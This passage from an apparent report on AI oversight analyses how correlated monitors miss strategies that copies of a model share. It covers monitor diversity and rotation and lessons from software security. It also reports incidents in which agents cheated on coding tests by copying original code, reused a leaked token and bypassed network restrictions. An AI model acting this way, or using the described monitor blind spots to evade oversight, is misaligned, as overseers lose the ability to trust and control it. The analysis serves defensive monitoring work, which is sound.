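| Five, independent | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

Five correlated monitors halve the number of misses against varied attempts. They reduce misses by 38% against a strategy selected from ten candidates, and by less than 1% against one selected from 100. Five independent monitors would remain highly effective in every column, so the loss of effectiveness comes from selection combined with a shared blind spot.

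Repeating a strategy has a separate effect from selecting one. If all 1,000 copies used the same randomly picked strategy, five correlated monitors would again halve the average number that evade detection, from 100 to 50. The chance of a complete failure would fall from 10% to 5%, but all 1,000 copies would still evade detection if one occurred.

People can select strategies too. Someone who tries 100 jailbreaks and keeps the one that works has searched as thoroughly as the training process in the last column, but the 99 failures are more likely to alert the company than failures during training are.

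A monitor stays more useful if it isn't used in the selection. If training selects only for passing the first monitor, the second catches 45% of the surviving strategies when ρ is 0.5, and 90% when the two monitors are independent. If all the copies use the same surviving strategy, these percentages are the chances that the second monitor catches every copy.

The table's figures apply to candidates that are random and unrelated. Training usually adjusts what already works, so 100 attempts may explore far fewer than 100 distinct strategies. But training may also use the monitors' scores to find a blind spot much faster than random search would. The real figures could therefore be better or worse.

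### Layers of different kinds

Defence in depth means using several protections so that one can hold when another fails. Two protections that work differently may still fail under the same condition. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines this possibility for seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, early deceptive tendencies in a model, collusion between AI systems, and safety training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

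| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model gives the ratings | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
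| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust internal signals for traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and training combines the results | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and easy to combine, but almost the same conditions may defeat them. All five conditions that may defeat human feedback may also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so a developer who uses all three has little protection if one of those conditions holds. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, the dangerous carry-over from safety training, which may defeat every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

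These ratings are the judgment of two researchers, who call their analysis highly exploratory. The table and the text are also inconsistent in places. In the table, deception and collusion are not problems for iterated amplification, but in the text both are possible. The number of conditions also doesn't reflect how likely each one is, so a technique with two conditions may be riskier than a technique with five.

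The paper leaves monitoring out of its comparison, but suggests that monitoring could complement the other techniques because it works so differently. The layers of a monitoring system can be compared in the same way. A model that believes its own false account may get past both a monitor that reads its written reasoning and a probe that looks for lies, because it isn't lying. A monitor that checks proposed actions against a list of forbidden ones doesn't depend on what the model believes. Anthropic's results on the Mythos 5 case, described earlier, fit this pattern. Similarly, a probe that reads activations as the model runs doesn't have to depend on records that agents can alter.

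The chance that every layer fails is at least the chance of a condition that defeats them all. Suppose five layers each fail independently 10% of the time, which gives a joint failure rate of one in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all five, the joint rate rises to about 1%. Adding a sixth layer with the same weakness leaves the rate at about 1%, but adding one that fails half the time and isn't affected by that condition cuts it to about 0.5%.

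## Defences that add diversity, and defences that use the sameness of copies

A company can also spread its risk by running several models, assigning different monitors to different instances, or replacing its monitors over time. Each of these reduces, in a different way, the chance that when one copy evades detection, the others do too. The sameness of copies can also help the defender, because a company that studies one copy learns something about the rest.

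### Several models in service

Suppose training has a 1% chance of giving a model a strategy that always gets past the monitor, and the monitor catches every attempt by a model without one. If one model makes all 1,000 attempts, the monitor has a 1% chance of missing them all. If four independently trained models make 250 attempts each, the average is still 10 misses, but the standard deviation falls from 99 to 50, and the chance of missing all 1,000 falls to one in 100 million. The chance that at least one model has such a strategy rises from 1% to 3.9%. Running several models therefore makes harm that needs many simultaneous successes less likely, but makes harm that needs only one success more likely.

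The protection shrinks quickly if the models tend to learn the same strategies. Under the common-shock formula with ρ = 0.5, the chance of missing all 1,000 attempts falls only to 0.5%, half the chance with one model. Models from different developers are still trained on similar text with similar methods, and the measured overlap in their ordinary errors suggests that they are unlikely to be independent. They can also influence one another through the environments they work in. OpenAI reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one of its models reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

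Each model also needs its own safety training, its own tests, and a probe fitted to its activations. If a company runs 2,000 independent test cases on a single model and its monitor misses none, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.15%. If it splits those cases evenly among four models and the monitor again misses none, the bound is 0.6% for each model. The company may also have to deploy a weaker or less reliable model to get any variety.

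### Different monitors for different instances

A company can keep one model and vary the monitors instead. Suppose it assigns one of four monitors at random to each instance, and only one of them misses the strategy that all the copies use. Each instance then has a 1 in 4 chance of passing unflagged. The chance that ten instances all pass is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million.

That calculation assumes that at least one monitor would catch the strategy. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all four share the blind spot. The chance that n instances all pass becomes

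0.05 + 0.95 × (1/4)^n

| Instances that use the strategy | Random assignment, one monitor of four misses it | Random assignment, with a 5% chance that all four miss it | One monitor for all instances, with the same 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 28.75% | 28.75% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 10.9% | 28.75% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 28.75% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 5.0001% | 28.75% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 5% | 28.75% |

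The second term vanishes as the number of instances, n, grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. After about five instances, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared blind spot, and only a monitor without that blind spot can reduce it.

Random assignment doesn't change the average miss rate, which is 28.75% per attempt in the last two columns. Its value depends on what the company does after an alert. Suppose 1,000 copies make their attempts one after another, and the company stops them all at the first alert. With one monitor for all copies, an average of 287.5 attempts get through. With random assignment, the average is about 50, almost all of it from the 5% of cases with no alert.

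For harm that needs only one success, random assignment can be worse. If ten copies act at once and one of the four monitors misses their strategy, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 94%, compared with 25% if a single randomly chosen monitor watches all ten. A company that fears this kind of harm would do better to run all four monitors on every instance. Copies would then get through only in the 5% of cases where all four fail, but the company would need about four times as much computing power and would have to deal with every monitor's false alarms.

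*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes an equivalent defence for software. The system runs several variants of a program on the same input and watches for differences in behaviour. An attacker has to defeat every variant at once, and the variants are built so that no single input can exploit them all. The paper calls this framework "secretless" because it doesn't depend on hiding which variant is running. Random assignment of monitors does need secrecy, because it loses its value if a copy can tell which monitor is watching it.

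The one-in-a-million figure also depends heavily on how good the other three monitors are. If each catches the strategy only half the time, an instance has a 62.5% chance of passing, and the chance that all ten pass is 0.9%, nearly 10,000 times as high.

OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged activity is an inexpensive method similar to random assignment. If the probes miss a strategy that the reviewer would recognise, and the sample consists of whole sessions, there is a 60% chance that it includes none of ten sessions using that strategy. For 100 sessions, the chance is 0.6%.

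### Monitors replaced over time

A company can also replace its monitor regularly, for example every month, so that a strategy that gets past one monitor may fail against the next. In web security, *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) combines diverse software with periodic renewal of the running systems, and lets an administrator balance risk tolerance against performance and cost. A company faces a similar trade-off when choosing how often to replace its monitor.

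In the example with four monitors, suppose the current one has missed a strategy. The probability of a shared blind spot then rises from 5% to 0.05/0.2875, or about 17%. Switching to any of the other three therefore has about an 83% chance of catching the strategy, and a second switch adds nothing. A new monitor can do better if it uses examples or methods that didn't exist when the company built the first four.

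Replacing the monitor may work better against copies of a model than against people. Human attackers can notice that a method has stopped working and look for another. A model's weights stay fixed between updates, so its copies will keep using a strategy that fails against the new monitor unless they adapt within a session or learn from each other's messages. This advantage may disappear if the company then trains the model on the new monitor's alerts, because that training could select for strategies the monitor misses.

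Each new monitor needs testing and its own threshold, and a change in the number of alerts may come from the new monitor rather than from a change in the model's behaviour. Running the old and new monitors side by side for a while makes the change easier to interpret but uses more computing power. If all the monitors use the same transcripts or are trained on the same labelled examples, replacing one with another can't remove a blind spot that comes from what they share.

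### What computer security learned about diversity

Computer security researchers have argued about the value of diversity since the 1990s. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) pointed out that because manufacturers made machines alike, an attack developed on one would probably work on thousands of others. They proposed randomly varying every detail that doesn't affect whether a program works correctly, so that attackers would have to tailor each attack to a particular machine.

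Forrest and colleagues tested a defence against buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than its reserved memory can hold, and the excess overwrites information that controls what the program does next. They modified a compiler (the software that turns source code into a runnable program) to add a random 8 to 64 bytes of padding to larger blocks of memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program. In tests on two other programs, the padding had a negligible effect on processor time, and they estimated that it would use 10% to 15% more of one kind of memory.

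This was a single demonstration against a simple attack, and the padding had only eight possible sizes. Forrest and colleagues also acknowledged that many security holes lie in what a program is designed to do. Every build of the program shares such a hole, however it arranges its memory.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists, applied the argument to the whole software market. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The report distinguished redundancy from diversity. Spare machines protect against random faults, but they don't help if one attack can reach every machine, since the spares have the same weakness. An industry association that had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance published the report, but stated that the authors had reached their conclusions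 independently.

Schneier, one of the seven, later described three flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). First, machines with the same software still differ in their settings, updates and surroundings, which is why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, he thought the argument understated the drawbacks of diversity, since experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. Third, he argued that two or three systems add little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties in a traditional potato crop, and an attacker may need to break only the weakest system.

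When the US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, it asked for expert advice. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, summarises the resulting workshop, which found that whether uniform or varied software is better depends on the type of attack. The last column of the table below extends the workshop's three types of attack to monitors.

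| Type of attack | Uniform software | Diverse software | Counterpart for monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration: exploits mistakes in setup | Helps, because experts can secure one setup | Hurts, because there are more setups to get right | A wrong threshold or a gap in coverage |
| Technology: exploits flaws in the software | Hurts, because every machine has the same flaw | Helps, because one attack doesn't work everywhere | A blind spot |
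| Trust: exploits machines' trust in one another | Doesn't solve the problem | Hurts, because the attacker can enter through any weak machine | Agents that rely on work from an agent with a weaker monitor |

The workshop recommended that the Air Force go ahead with uniform software and add automated diversity of the kind Forrest and colleagues had proposed. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) reached the same conclusion and called the combination a very sensible defence.

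The workshop also listed limits to automated diversity. It works only with some probability, and it often turns a break-in into a crash, which helps little when a system has to keep running. Shared standards are also a form of monoculture. Researchers had no measure of diversity that could predict how well a system would resist a given class of attack. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) studied vulnerability records for operating systems in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* and made the related point that the security gain from diversity depends on whether the systems fail differently.

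### Where the comparison with software fails

In computer security, defenders vary their machines because one attack may be used against many of them. If the shared strategy is treated as the attack and the monitors as the machines, the same reasoning supports giving different instances different monitors. It is much less relevant to running several models, because a company that does this is diversifying its possible adversaries, and network defenders can't choose their attackers.

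Partial diversity also helps a company that monitors copies of a model more than it helps someone defending a network against worms. If half the machines in a network have a flaw, a worm can still take over that half, so using two kinds of machine is only modestly better than using one. But if half the copies face a monitor that catches their strategy, the company will probably learn of it within a few attempts and can stop the other half too. Failed attacks are also more useful to the company, because an attempt that fails to get past a monitor produces an alert, while a failed attack on an ordinary network may crash a server.

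Automated diversity is harder to apply to deception monitors. A compiler can change the layout of a program's memory without changing what the program does, but nobody has shown how to shift a deception monitor's blind spots at random while keeping its accuracy. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew a new set of example prompts for a jailbreak detector, its blind spots moved, which suggests that this might be possible. If deception monitors behave similarly, a company could cheaply build several versions and assign them at random, although they would all use the same basic method.

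### One catch as evidence about every copy

If a company catches one person using a jailbreak, it learns little about whether an unrelated user has one. A confirmed case of deception by one copy reveals much more about the others. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that training gave a model a strategy it uses in 30% of sessions of some kind, and that otherwise this deception happens by accident once in 100,000 sessions. The operator examines one such session at random and confirms that the model deceived its overseers. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the strategy is now

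(0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.00001)

which is 99.7%. The inference depends on how the operator found the case. If the operator had searched 100,000 of these sessions with a reliable method and found only one case, an accident would be the better explanation, since the strategy would have produced about 30,000. A catch also says nothing about situations that most copies never meet. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents that OpenAI launched seem never to have found the message board.

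Security researchers have used the sameness of software in a similar way. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, in *Software Self-Healing Using Collaborative Application Communities*, had many copies of one program share the work of looking for attacks. Each copy closely checks a different part of the program, because checking all of it would slow the copy down too much. When one copy detects an attack, it alerts the others, and they all protect the part that was attacked. In the researchers' best case, each copy of the Apache web server slowed down by only 6% in a community of 15,000, compared with about 73% in a community of 15. A new attack may still succeed against the first copies it reaches.

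A company can likewise send a small share of sessions to an expensive reviewer and apply what it finds to all of them. If it samples a share f of sessions at random, and the reviewer recognises a strategy with probability c, the average number of bad sessions up to and including the first catch is

1/(f·c)

If the reviewer always recognises the strategy, discovery takes about 500 bad sessions at a 0.2% sampling rate, which Anthropic has used for some of its traffic, and about 20 at 5%. A rare strategy takes longer to discover, but about the same number of bad sessions happen first, because the formula doesn't depend on rarity.

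After catching one case, a company can search its saved logs for the same pattern and may find others that the monitor missed. Digital Trends, citing an Axios report based on unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by AI agents, many of them undisclosed. Some come from the companies' own adversarial tests, so the total isn't a count of real attacks. Different incidents can share a pattern. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI described the wiki incident as "an instance of misalignment similar" to the Hugging Face breach.

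A company that runs several models gives up part of this advantage. If it divides traffic equally among four models that learned different strategies, then when it catches one, it learns nothing about the strategies of the other three-quarters of its instances. Varying the monitors doesn't have this drawback, because the company still runs one model and learns about it from every catch.

### Comparing whole groups of agents

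Searching logs requires knowing what to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding misbehaviour that no one has described yet. The researchers gave a capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, an example in which an agent looked up the solution to a coding task in the project's saved history. The model classified this as routine behaviour, and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the issue.

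Hodoscope breaks agents' transcripts into single actions, and a language model summarises what each action did and why. The software then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map so that similar actions lie close together. For each group of agents g, such as all the runs of one model, it estimates how densely the group's actions fill each point p on the map, and compares this with the average of the other groups:

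Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

A high value marks something one group does much more than the others. A person then reads examples from that area and decides whether they are a problem. The tool can also rank the actions in a suggested reading order, and the researchers measured how far down the ranking the first clear case of cheating came.

| Test | Groups compared | Actions read before a clear case, using Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
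|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 and other models | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks and on ordinary ones | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 and four other models | 3 | 29 |

In the ImpossibleBench test, only 1.1% of the actions were clear cases. The three tests covered more than 63,000 actions, and each discovery took the researchers less than ten minutes of reading. A standard method for finding unusual actions did worse than Hodoscope on all three tests, even though the researchers tuned it using the right answers. One reason is that it can't distinguish a single odd action from a pattern that a whole group shares. Hodoscope looks for shared patterns, so it works better when many copies behave alike.

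The Commit0 result was a new discovery. Agents were supposed to rewrite missing code, but some copied the original from the project's history. After the organisers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its runs took almost four times as long. Four other models' scores fell by about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, each of those four drops is about two tasks and could partly be chance. MiniMax-M2.5's five-task drop and longer running time are stronger evidence of copying.

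The method needs a comparison group, and its signal weakens when every group misbehaves equally often. If 2% of actions are deceptive in one model and none are in another, that area of the map stands out, but it doesn't if the rate is 2% in both. An earlier version of a model can serve as the comparison, but it won't reveal a strategy that both versions learned. Behaviour that appears in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster either. All three tests involved cheating on coding tasks, which a reader can recognise from the action itself, so they don't show how well the method would find deception that looks like ordinary work.

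### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI paused training of its top AI models in September 2026 after detecting a single incident. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the incident from OpenAI's own account. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to identify a blog's author using only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

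OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training reward had already correctly penalised the behaviour.

Abandoning the model dealt with whatever it had learned, which every copy would have. The pause extended to models with other weights because they might have been able to use the same gap, and pausing only copies of one model would have left it open to them.

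The monitoring raised an alert, but the response was slower than intended. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether it should stop at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A company that can stop every copy at once gets the full benefit only if the stop works and everyone knows when to use it.

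The gap was in a type of control that OpenAI had recently been strengthening. After the July incident, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access across its research systems. In its technical report on that incident, OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent of one another. After the September incident, the company added blocking controls at two independent layers.

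News reports differ on what prompted the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites over the summer, and that it was the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge. A pause of this size shows that a company can treat a model as a single unit, but it is expensive enough that a company may hesitate to order one after an ambiguous alert.

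### When one fix reaches every copy

A fix can go to every copy at once, but only after someone has caught the strategy. In the example with four monitors, there is a 5% chance that the monitors share a blind spot and nobody ever catches it. Having a reviewer sample a larger share of sessions doesn't help if the reviewer has the same blind spot, because c in the formula is then zero.

The company also has to identify the cause of a bad action, which may be the weights, the prompt, a message from another agent or a fault in the environment. Each needs a different fix. When OpenAI cleared the message board that its agents had used before the Hugging Face incident, it removed one channel but not the tendency to look for others. In the Commit0 case, the scores fell once the project history was removed, which helped confirm the cause.

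Retraining the model is riskier, because it may teach every copy a strategy that is harder to see. Zhong and colleagues cite OpenAI research which found that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning may push them out of the readable text instead of removing them. Suppose a model deceives its overseers 100 times per million sessions, and the monitor catches 95 of these cases. Retraining might eliminate the 95 and leave the other 5, or it might lead the model to deceive in the way the monitor misses all 100 times. Alerts fall from 95 to zero in both cases, so the operator can't tell from them which happened. A second monitor that was not used in the retraining has a better chance of distinguishing the two outcomes.

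Changing the monitor can also reduce detection. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to monitors' instructions. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36.3% to 43.7%, but that of the stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 86.0% to 58.0%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led the stronger monitor to focus on particular kinds of cheating. A company that made the same change to every monitor after catching cheating could make its best monitors worse.

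Releasing a fix to a small share of instances first would limit any damage it caused. New behaviour in those instances would also stand out when compared with the rest. But the other instances would keep the known fault in the meantime, and the comparison would not reveal a strategy that both versions used equally often.
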